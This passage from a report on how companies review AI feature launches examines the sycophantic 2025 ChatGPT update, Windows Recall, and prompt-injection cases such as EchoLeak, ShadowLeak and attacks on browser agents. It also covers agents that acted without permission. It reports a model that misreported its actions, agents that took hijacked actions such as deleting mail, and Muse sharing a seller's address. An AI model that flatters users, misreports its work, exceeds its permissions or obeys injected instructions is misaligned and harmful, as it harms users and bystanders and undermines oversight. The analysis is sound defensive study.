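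Harmful features may also be rarer than 5 in 100. If only 1 in 100 is harmful and the gate is just as accurate, then for every 100 features it prevents 0.6 harmful launches on average and wrongly delays about 10 features. A harmful launch would have to cost more than 17 times as much as a delay for the gate to be worthwhile.

Letting executives overrule reviewers can help or hurt, depending on how well they can tell a sound objection from a weak one. Suppose an executive immediately releases 9 of the 13 blocked features, 8 harmless and 1 harmful. The company avoids eight delays but has one more harmful launch, which is worth it if *H* is less than eight times *D*. An executive who picked nine at random would release about two harmful features. A company could check how well its executives judge objections by examining past overrides.

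For LLM features, nobody seems to have published the main numbers in this calculation: how many proposed features are harmful, what share of those a gate catches, how many harmless ones it delays, and what a harmful launch costs on average. The cost of a delay is the easiest to estimate because the product team has a sales forecast, but the people who made that forecast want to launch. A/B tests don't supply the missing numbers, since they mostly measure how users respond to a feature and can easily miss a rare leak.

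A company could measure some of this itself. It could plant flaws in some features, without telling reviewers which ones, and count how many flaws they find. For wrongful delays, it could ask a second team to re-examine a random sample of blocked features, or release the less dangerous ones to a few volunteers. The harm from launches is harder to estimate, because one very bad launch could do more harm than hundreds of slightly bad ones, and a company that has never had a very bad launch has no data on how much harm one would do.

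## Company accounts of launches they reversed: the 2025 ChatGPT update and Windows Recall

Companies seldom publish figures on how often their launches go wrong, but they sometimes explain a single failure. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it, then described how it had passed review. In June 2024, Microsoft pulled a feature called Recall from its new PCs five days before they went on sale, but gave much less detail about how the feature had reached that stage. The OpenAI staff who had doubts about the ChatGPT update were closer to safety reviewers than to security reviewers, while the objections to Recall were mostly about security and privacy.

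### How the ChatGPT update passed review

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem from May 2, lists more serious effects, including "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects examples that users reported, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a person's decision to stop taking medication.

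For each update, OpenAI's staff separately test many small changes to the model's training, then combine them into a single model, which goes through several checks.

OpenAI's offline evaluations scored a model's answers to fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The April update generally did well on them. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm a malicious user could cause and bad answers to questions about suicide or health. OpenAI also measured how often its models deceived people or made things up, but mainly to track progress, so a poor result wouldn't normally stop a release. It did red teaming and tested for dangers such as bioweapons only with its most capable models and products that brought new risks.

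OpenAI didn't publish the update's safety scores. They were probably good, because only the versions with the highest scores for intelligence and safety went on to an A/B test, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred and how they used ChatGPT. The users liked the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people were also more likely to return to it daily.

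Experienced model designers also talked to the new version, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some worried about its changed tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, ruled out sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

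OpenAI had good scores and satisfied users, but its testers had raised what it called "subjective flags". It launched the update and, a week later, described that decision as "the wrong call".

The decision to release the update looks worse in hindsight. To judge it fairly, an outsider would need to know how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it hasn't published what testers thought of the others. If testers complained about every change of tone, a manager had some reason to discount their complaints about this one.

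But OpenAI could have delayed the update briefly to ask the testers what felt off and write a few dozen prompts to check it. This would probably have taken days, and OpenAI has not mentioned any outside deadline. Researchers had also already published sets of sycophancy questions that anyone could use, including one from Anthropic.

### Why users' approval was misleading

The update's training made the problem harder to see in the A/B test. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users, and engineers decide how much each signal counts.

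The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for two-fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each shifted a fifth of the weight to users' ratings would therefore look harmless if engineers tested them separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

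OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish the real weights. It also thought ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had made the flattery worse in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that staff had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, Joanne Jang, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

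The A/B test then measured much the same thing as the new training signal, users' approval, so a model that had learned to win that approval would do well in it. Sycophancy was common enough to show up in the test, where it counted as a success.

The mail assistant from the earlier example could go wrong in the same way if it learned from users' ratings. People might prefer summaries that made their inbox sound under control, and not notice the problem until they missed a deadline. A reviewer who suspected this would need a measure that didn't depend on users' satisfaction, such as the share of urgent messages mentioned in the summaries.

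### What OpenAI's account left out

Users noticed the flattery almost immediately. OpenAI watched their reactions for two days, then changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said little more than that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison called it "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer postmortem, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI could easily have left out its testers' doubts, so its admission that it overruled them is probably reliable.

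The testers' warning may have been clearer than OpenAI suggested, though. In the postmortem, the company wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, thought the new version was too eager to validate users. Three said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be literally true if that discussion never became part of the formal test results. OpenAI mainly needed better tests if the testers had only a vague feeling, but it mainly needed to listen to them if they had already identified the problem.

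The employees may also remember their doubts as clearer than they were. The Times published its investigation seven months after the launch, when OpenAI was facing five wrongful-death lawsuits. Some employees spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, while others had the company's permission to speak. The Model Behavior team wasn't entirely independent of the product, since it had helped make ChatGPT's voice warmer.

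The postmortem contains less about commercial reasons. OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among its A/B test measures but explained the launch by saying that users had liked the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. Some of those people may find ChatGPT useful and others may be lonely or unwell, but the return rate doesn't distinguish between them.

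OpenAI's postmortem also leaves out a problem with the version the company restored. OpenAI told users that they now had a more balanced GPT-4o. But *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophantic and annoying". The restored version, from late March, was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI in effect decided to ship a version with a known problem.

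The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporting doesn't establish that any particular update caused these crises. The April version was available for only a few days, while the March version was the default for much longer.

### Whether OpenAI has followed its new rule

In the postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release.

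OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes results that the company published with GPT-5 in August 2025. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Because GPT-5 did well, these results don't show whether a bad score would have delayed the launch. The article also raises the worry that a model trained to avoid obvious flattery will learn to flatter more subtly.

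Other tests came after the launch. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said it was still working on better benchmarks for conversations about mental and emotional distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update that October, for which the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts, reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. That same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

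The best evidence for the new rule came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model didn't always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

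The cancellation was expensive. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, a commentary for the news site Transformer, Jackson (2026) notes that it came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He adds that some people would suspect a publicity stunt, but that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI had used its measurements of deception mostly to track progress in spring 2025, but this time poor results on deception helped stop the release of a flagship model.

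Scrapping the GPT-6.1 Astra launch satisfied only part of the promise, because OpenAI had numbers to support the decision. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Jain's statement that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. In April 2025, by contrast, testers' impressions were the only evidence against a model that had done well on everything else. OpenAI doesn't seem to have disclosed a case in which such impressions alone blocked a launch. Such a case might never become public, because a company can delay or change a model before anyone outside expects it.

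The standard a model must meet is also unclear. If OpenAI requires each model to do at least as well as the last, a bad model makes it easier for the next one to pass. Jackson points out that GPT-6 Astra was already on sale when the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. He thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision about GPT-6.1, but that a government, not the company, should decide whether such a model is safe to release.

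### How outsiders stopped Recall

Microsoft announced Recall soon after telling its staff to put security first. It had started its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023, after Chinese hackers broke into US officials' email accounts on its servers. On May 3, 2024, it declared security its top priority. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to "do security" when it conflicted with another priority, even if that meant delaying new features.

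Seventeen days later, on May 20, Microsoft introduced Recall as a main feature of its new Copilot+ PCs. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores it on the computer. AI software on the machine analyses the screenshots so users can find a half-remembered page or message by describing it. Microsoft sold Recall as an AI feature, though it isn't clearly an LLM integration, since it mainly searches old screenshots rather than writing answers. The company planned to release a preview with the PCs on June 18.

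The security researcher Kevin Beaumont got hold of Recall before then. He copied his own database off his computer and built a website that could instantly search any Recall database. *Microsoft windows recall ai screenshots security privacy issues*, an article in The Verge from early June 2024, quotes his warning that attackers could collect everything a person had looked at "within seconds". He held back the technical details to give Microsoft time to respond. The Verge's reporter found that Recall was on by default in a prerelease version, and that setup offered no direct way to turn it off.

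Microsoft had given the impression that the stored data was encrypted and safe from remote attackers, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's Recall delayed once again as roll-out fiasco continues* (2024). Beaumont showed that an attacker could reach the data remotely. A conventional threat model for Recall would cover what malware running on the user's PC could read, so the problem had little to do with the unpredictability of AI.

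On June 7, Microsoft tried to keep the launch date by restricting the feature. It announced in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to prove their presence through the Windows Hello sign-in system before searching their history. Windows would decrypt screenshots only after that check, and Microsoft had also encrypted the search index.

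Six days later, Microsoft dropped the planned release date and decided to offer Recall first to members of the Windows Insider Program, who volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows. Earlier that day, the company's president, Brad Smith, had told Congress that cybersecurity was "more important even than the company's work on artificial intelligence". Axios' *Microsoft slows Recall release to test security* (2024) called the decision the first major test of the new policy.

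The policy alone didn't stop Recall, since it was in force when Microsoft announced the feature. *In depth with Windows 11 Recall* (2025) attributes the delay to an outcry from security researchers, reporters and users. Smith's appearance before Congress probably added to the pressure, but no published evidence separates its effect from that of Beaumont's demonstration.

### The missing record of Recall's first security review

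It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft's security reviewers examined Recall before May 20, or what they said if they did. The company had for many years required a security review before release, and it also required Deployment Safety Board approval for features that used large language models. It hasn't published a sign-off for the first version of Recall.

Microsoft tested Recall internally. Its June 7 post described employees who liked finding things they had seen on the web and others who used Recall to review an online course. This feedback was about whether people enjoyed Recall, and the post contains no results from anyone who tried to break into it.

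In *Recall Recalled*, Cherry (2024), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, a firm that studies the company, wrote that Recall had been "a tightly guarded secret" and never had a public preview. He added that it "appears" Microsoft developed Recall without any security review of its design or deployment. He inferred this from the product's flaws and had no internal record to cite.

Axios, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft created Recall before it began implementing the Secure Future Initiative. That might explain why the new policy had little influence on the design. But older rules already required a review, and Microsoft had 17 days between declaring security its top priority and announcing Recall.

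Nothing Microsoft has published shows why security reviewers didn't stop Recall. They may not have seen it in time, or they may have missed the flaw, perhaps because they assumed that Windows would keep attackers out of the user's account. They may also have found the flaw and lost the argument, as the testers at OpenAI did. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. In any case, secrecy would have made a mistake more likely, because fewer people could examine the feature and those who could were more likely to be working on it.

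### The redesign and the problems since

Microsoft announced a more thorough redesign on September 27, 2024. Its *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) says that Recall stays off unless users turn it on and that they can remove it completely. A security chip protects the encryption keys for the screenshots. Recall decrypts and searches the screenshots inside an enclave, an area of memory that even the computer's administrator can't read. It also tries to avoid saving passwords, national ID numbers and credit card numbers.

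The company also listed three reviews. An internal team of security engineers who attack Microsoft's own products had spent "months" on design reviews and penetration tests. An outside firm had done its own design review and penetration test, and staff had completed a responsible-AI impact assessment. Microsoft gave no start dates, so the internal team could have done all its work between the June withdrawal and the September post. Microsoft also didn't name the outside firm or publish the reviewers' findings, so the list is evidence that it looked for problems but not of how many it found or fixed.

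Microsoft had promised the test version to Windows Insiders within weeks, but postponed it to October and then to December 2024. It told ITPro that it was "taking additional time to refine the experience". Ordinary owners of Copilot+ PCs began receiving Recall in April 2025, ten months after the original date.

Some objections remained. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security red flags* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's information security office warned on April 14, 2025, that Recall posed "substantial and unacceptable security, legality, and privacy challenges" and strongly urged administrators to disable it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Rolls Recall Feature Out to General Public After Privacy Backlash* noted that Recall showed when it was filtering sensitive material but not what it was leaving out. Users had to scroll through their history to see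 what it had saved.

GeekWire also describes a newer attack by Alexander Hagenah, a security specialist at a Swiss company that runs stock exchanges. He says malware without administrator rights can copy Recall's screenshots as they pass through the PC's memory. Microsoft maintains that Recall is safe, but a weakness might remain in how it displays screenshots. According to Microsoft's 2024 description, the window in which users view their history runs outside the enclave, and Recall has to send screenshots there to display them.

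The redesign still seems to have helped. In 2024 Beaumont could copy a stored database and search all of it, while Hagenah describes catching screenshots on their way to the screen. Fewer people are also exposed, because Recall is optional and, according to GeekWire in April 2026, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it. But the main worry in 2024 was malware on the user's own PC, and Hagenah's work suggests that Microsoft hasn't fully dealt with it.

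### Comparing the two reversals

People inside OpenAI noticed a problem with the ChatGPT update but couldn't stop the launch. Outsiders stopped Microsoft's launch of Recall, and nobody outside the company knows whether anyone inside had tried. Unlike OpenAI's testers, Beaumont could demonstrate the flaw with a working search page and publish his criticism without asking a manager.

Outsiders also had time to examine Recall because Microsoft announced it four weeks before the planned release, and the first version never reached the general public. OpenAI expected its update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so most of the roughly 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week first encountered it in their own chats.

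OpenAI could reverse the ChatGPT update in about a day because the model ran on its own servers. Microsoft needed months to change how Recall stored and protected data. A company that can undo a launch quickly has less reason to wait for a reviewer, but OpenAI couldn't undo the conversations people had already had. Microsoft then released Recall first to volunteers in the Windows Insider program, and OpenAI said it would sometimes offer early versions to users who wanted to test them. Volunteers would probably catch obvious flattery, but they are less likely to include many of the people a sycophantic chatbot could harm most.

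Neither company identified who approved the original launch. Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the ChatGPT update and what scores it had needed to pass, but OpenAI's postmortem includes neither answer. Microsoft barely acknowledged a mistake in its posts. In its June 7 announcement, it described the criticism as a "clear signal" that it could make Recall easier to choose and improve its safeguards, but it didn't explain why the original safeguards were inadequate.

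A company writing about its own failure has reasons to leave out details such as managers' names. Investors, regulators and injured users' lawyers will read the account, and a named manager could be blamed for a decision that several people made. The company also chooses where the account starts. OpenAI started with the April update, and that choice made the restored March version look like the solution.

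Companies usually publish these accounts after the public has noticed a problem. They have less reason to write about a harmful feature that nobody complained about, or one that a reviewer stopped, so readers can't tell from published postmortems how often reviews work. The accounts are most useful where a company admits something against its own interest, as OpenAI did when it said it had overruled its testers. A company's claims about how well it fixed the problem need outside confirmation, which Georgetown Law found OpenAI had not arranged by July 2025.

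## Vulnerability reports, and features released with known weaknesses

Outside researchers find many of the flaws in shipped AI features. Their reports usually cover what an attacker could have reached, when they told the company and when it fixed the problem. The company doesn't choose where the account begins, as it does in its own postmortem. These reports mostly concern security reviewers' work, but much of the trouble with the AI agents of autumn 2026 involved no attacker and would have fallen to safety or privacy reviewers.

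### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. It searches for relevant material and passes it to a language model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft about a flaw they called EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could send one email and extract any data in Copilot's context, meaning the material it had gathered to answer a question.

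The attack relied on prompt injection. When an employee asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the stranger's email together with confidential documents, and the model would follow the email's instructions. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the usual last step in such attacks, in which the system puts private data into the address of a link to the attacker's server. EchoLeak's victim didn't have to click on anything. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' objection that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. David C's rule, that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger, would have prevented this.

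Microsoft finished the fix in May, about four months after the report, which is longer than the 90 days many security researchers give a company before they publish. Aim Labs published its findings on June 11. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that customers were vulnerable without having changed any settings.

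Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install to get the fix, and outsiders can't compare the old version with the repaired one. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, but GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* shows only a dash where the affected version number would normally go. Microsoft was in the best position to check for earlier attacks, but it also had the most to lose from finding one.

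Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack that people had already seen in a dozen products, so a reviewer examining Copilot had plenty of examples to test. Microsoft had evidently considered the danger. Aim Labs reported that Copilot already had a filter for injected instructions and a rule that removed links to outside sites, and that EchoLeak got past both.

### Flaws in ChatGPT's agents

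OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. A user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee, and a planted email contained instructions to send an employee's name and address to an outside website. In testing, the attack worked half the time.

The example appears to match ShadowLeak, an attack that the security company Radware made public that September. Radware said it had told OpenAI about the flaw in June and that OpenAI had fixed it by early August. Radware reported no known victims.

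A 50% success rate is 25 times the rate in the invented mail assistant's test, and a product team could hardly dismiss it as a fluke. But the request used in the test suited the attack unusually well, because the user told ChatGPT to check every source that might help. The rate for ordinary requests was probably lower.

OpenAI itself found another flaw, this one in Atlas, the web browser it released in October 2025. It trained a language model to attack Atlas's agent mode, which reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. The attacking model proposed a hostile text, tried it in a simulator, used the agent's reasoning to see what had gone wrong, and tried again. In a demonstration OpenAI published that December, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation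 letter instead.

By then OpenAI had given all Atlas users a model retrained to resist such attacks. OpenAI didn't say in its post whether Atlas's usual confirmation step for emails was active in the demonstration.

The automated attacker also found strategies that OpenAI's human red team had missed and no outsider had reported. If the human testing took place before the launch, this is unusually direct evidence of what the launch review missed. OpenAI didn't publish the number of new strategies or how often they worked.

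### Whether reviewers had warned about the flaws

None of these cases shows whether a reviewer had warned about the flaw. Microsoft's reviewers may have tested Copilot's filters and found nothing, or they may have found a weakness that an executive accepted while engineers improved the filters. The CVE entry would look the same either way. The public record is similarly incomplete about Recall's first security review.

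The number of published flaws doesn't show how often reviews fail. Researchers concentrate on popular products, and a flaw that a reviewer catches before launch never gets a CVE number. A company with strict reviews that pays outsiders well for finding bugs could have more published flaws than a careless company that nobody examines.

When a company announces a weakness at launch, it is easier to tell what the company knew. Someone inside must have recognised the problem, and the company chose to ship anyway.

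### Anthropic's pilot and OpenAI's releases

In August 2025, Anthropic released an extension that let its Claude model operate the Chrome browser, but only to 1,000 subscribers to its expensive Max plan. Its announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards, in 123 tests covering 29 attack scenarios. In one successful attack, an email posing as a security notice led Claude to delete the user's messages without asking.

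Anthropic then let users choose which sites Claude could visit, made Claude ask permission before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, and blocked some categories of site, including financial services. With these safeguards, attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

A reviewer could reasonably have refused to approve the product when one in nine attacks succeeded. The small audience made that rate easier to accept, and both sides could work to lower it before widening access. When Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025, it reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against a newer model on a different test, and warned that this was still a meaningful risk.

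A lower attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer victims. If every user met one attack like those in the tests, a pilot with 1,000 users would have 112 victims at a rate of 11.2%, while a release to 100,000 users would have 1,000 victims at a rate of 1%. Most users won't meet such an attack, but a company should still consider the size of the audience along with the success rate.

OpenAI also began with a small group, offering Operator, its earliest browser agent, as a research preview to American subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Operator System Card* that instructions on other people's websites could mislead the agent. The company made Operator refuse high-risk tasks and ask before critical actions, and it monitored for attacks. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI expanded on those controls that July for its next agent, which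 could also run code, though with limited network access.

Atlas reached many more people because OpenAI offered the browser to Mac users generally, though only paying subscribers got agent mode. Willison (2025) complained in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that the launch post mostly referred readers to the system card for the July agent. Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, then called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" in a long post.

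Both companies admitted the weakness, but Anthropic's announcement was more useful for settling an argument. A reviewer can ask whether the 11.2% figure has fallen far enough to let in more users. "Unsolved" is accurate but will probably remain so at every later launch, so it can't help anyone decide when to widen access.

### Muse

Meta announced Muse, a personal agent for adults, on September 8, 2026, and emphasized its safety and privacy (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Later that month Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace.

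Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises what the Guardian learned from Robb, the seller, and Usman, the buyer. Muse agreed a price with Usman and gave him Robb's address. Usman arrived some hours later with his wife and daughter. He wrote that he was there, got the reply "yep I'm here!" and left after 20 minutes. Robb knew nothing about the sale or the visit, and Usman thought he had been talking to Robb the whole time.

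Usman asked a seller the usual questions and Muse answered them; nobody had attacked the agent. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location but said he had never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. A designer could plausibly assume that a pickup address is meant to be shared with the person picking up. Muse could have avoided the problem by asking Robb before sending the address.

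*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong, and that Robb and Usman made amends.

Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) draws on internal posts in which Meta employees later reported stranger behaviour. Meta's new app had more than 10 million downloads. One employee had been getting fishing forecasts from Muse when it added balances for two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the balances belonged to someone else. Others received messages about childcare they hadn't requested and products they hadn't ordered.

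The employees suspected that Muse was mixing up accounts, which would be a serious leak. But Muse also made up information about purchases, so it may have made up the balances too. The employee who received the message could not tell which had happened, but Meta's engineers could by checking whether another user had those balances.

Another employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She called it "an extreme privacy violation". A colleague had found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Signal encrypts messages in transit, but notifications can display their text, so Muse could read them without breaking the encryption.

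A privacy review should catch this default, because a reviewer can find it by installing the app and checking its permissions. Meta had planned in 2025 to let software make most of its risk decisions, but it isn't publicly known whether software or a person approved this setting, or whether anyone objected.

### Dots

OpenAI launched its own always-on agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026, using its GPT-6 Astra model. Their tasks include scheduling meetings, booking travel and writing software, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace for each dot, rules that users can write, and a separate check before a dot acts.

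OpenAI had published more about the remaining weakness than it had for Atlas. Four days before the launch, it disclosed that its automated testing had found prompt injections that copied themselves. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, explains that agents in a simulation put the hostile text into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI compared this to a computer worm. It had seen no effect outside the simulation and planned to train future models to resist such injections.

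In October OpenAI reported prompt-injection results for GPT-6 Sol, a different model from the one behind dots. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in material such as emails and web pages. About 1 in 35 indirect attacks therefore succeeded, and an agent that works through a user's inbox mostly faces this kind. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported the same pattern in an earlier model in August.

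No incident involving dots that is comparable to Robb's seems to have become public by early December 2026. Dots had fewer potential victims because OpenAI at first limited them to its more expensive subscriptions. Fortune reported that on December 2 the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. OpenAI hasn't said what result, if any, it required before doing so. Extending a release to cheaper subscriptions in stages is a safety measure only if bad results can stop the next stage.

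### Settling a dispute that tests can't settle

More laboratory tests won't end the argument over the mail assistant, but the product team and the reviewer can still agree on how much harm the company is willing to risk while it learns more.

In a staged release, the two sides decide beforehand how many people get the feature and which results would lead them to widen access or stop the release. The size of the group determines which problems they are likely to see, provided someone notices and reports them. A fault that affects 3 users in 1,000 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 1,000. One that affects 1 in 100,000 has only a 1% chance of appearing there, but it would reach about 100 people in an app with 10 million users.

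Self-copying attacks are even harder to catch in a small release. Suppose a compromised agent emails the attack to 200 contacts, and it succeeds against 2.87% of the agents that read it, the failure rate in the GPT-6 Sol test. If every contact used such an agent, each compromised agent would compromise 5.74 others on average. If only 1% did, the average would be 0.06 and the attack would die out. It would keep spreading once more than about 17% of contacts used such agents. A company could complete several stages of a release without trouble and then have a worm spread at the next stage. The reviewer should ask for a simulation of the full audience as well as results from the small one.

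Removing a capability makes part of the dispute unnecessary. When Anthropic blocked financial sites, its staff no longer had to agree on how often an attacker could make Claude misuse an online bank account. The product team still needs to know what evidence would justify restoring the capability.

A confirmation step leaves the decision to the user, who knows what they want. Robb could have said at once whether to send his address to Usman. If users caught nine wrong actions out of ten, the mail assistant's 2% would fall to 0.2%. Busy users may catch fewer. An agent that works while the user is away must either wait for an answer or act without one. OpenAI's separate check for dots may help, though if another language model does the checking, some attacks could fool both models.

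Public disclosure lets customers learn about the problem before they connect their accounts, though it doesn't stop an attack. It also keeps the reviewer's objection on record after the launch. A company that has published its failure rate can't later claim that nobody knew, and outsiders can check whether the next version has improved. For a reviewer who can't block the launch, getting the failure rate published may be a realistic second choice.

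### Whether users can judge the risk

One objection to disclosure is that it moves the risk to people who can't judge it. A user who reads that 1% of attacks succeed doesn't know how many attacks to expect or how much harm a successful one would do. The company knows more about both but still leaves the decision to the user.

The advice that comes with these products can also conflict with the reason people buy them. In December 2025, OpenAI recommended that Atlas users stay logged out of websites when possible and avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed." Nine months later, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* advertised agents "built to handle everything", which would be of little use to someone who strictly followed the earlier advice.

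Users can't always undo a decision to give an agent access to their data. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* warns that agents may behave unexpectedly after people give them access to personal data.

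People who don't use an agent never get to decide whether to accept its risks. Usman hadn't installed Muse, and his wife and daughter hadn't agreed to wait outside a stranger's building for it. The employee's sister had chosen an encrypted app for her message. Krištopaitytė (2026) raises the same concern in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* about the friends, relatives and contacts whose details an agent may remember. A warning on the user's screen can't settle the matter fairly for people who never see it, so the company should restrict what the agent may do with their information.

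Companies reply that some problems appear only in use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that testing both before and after deployment helps the company better understand hazards "as they emerge in real-world contexts". This is partly right. If Muse did mix up accounts, the fault may have depended on many people using it at once, and a tester with a few accounts could easily have missed it.

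The reply is less convincing for Robb's address. People use Facebook Marketplace to sell second-hand goods to strangers, and two testers could have found the problem in an afternoon. Learning from use is also a better argument for a pilot with 1,000 people than for a mass release. According to the Guardian, Muse came out in the United States on September 22 and had 3 million downloads within a week.

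## Press reports from inside companies: Google Bard and ChatGPT's adult mode

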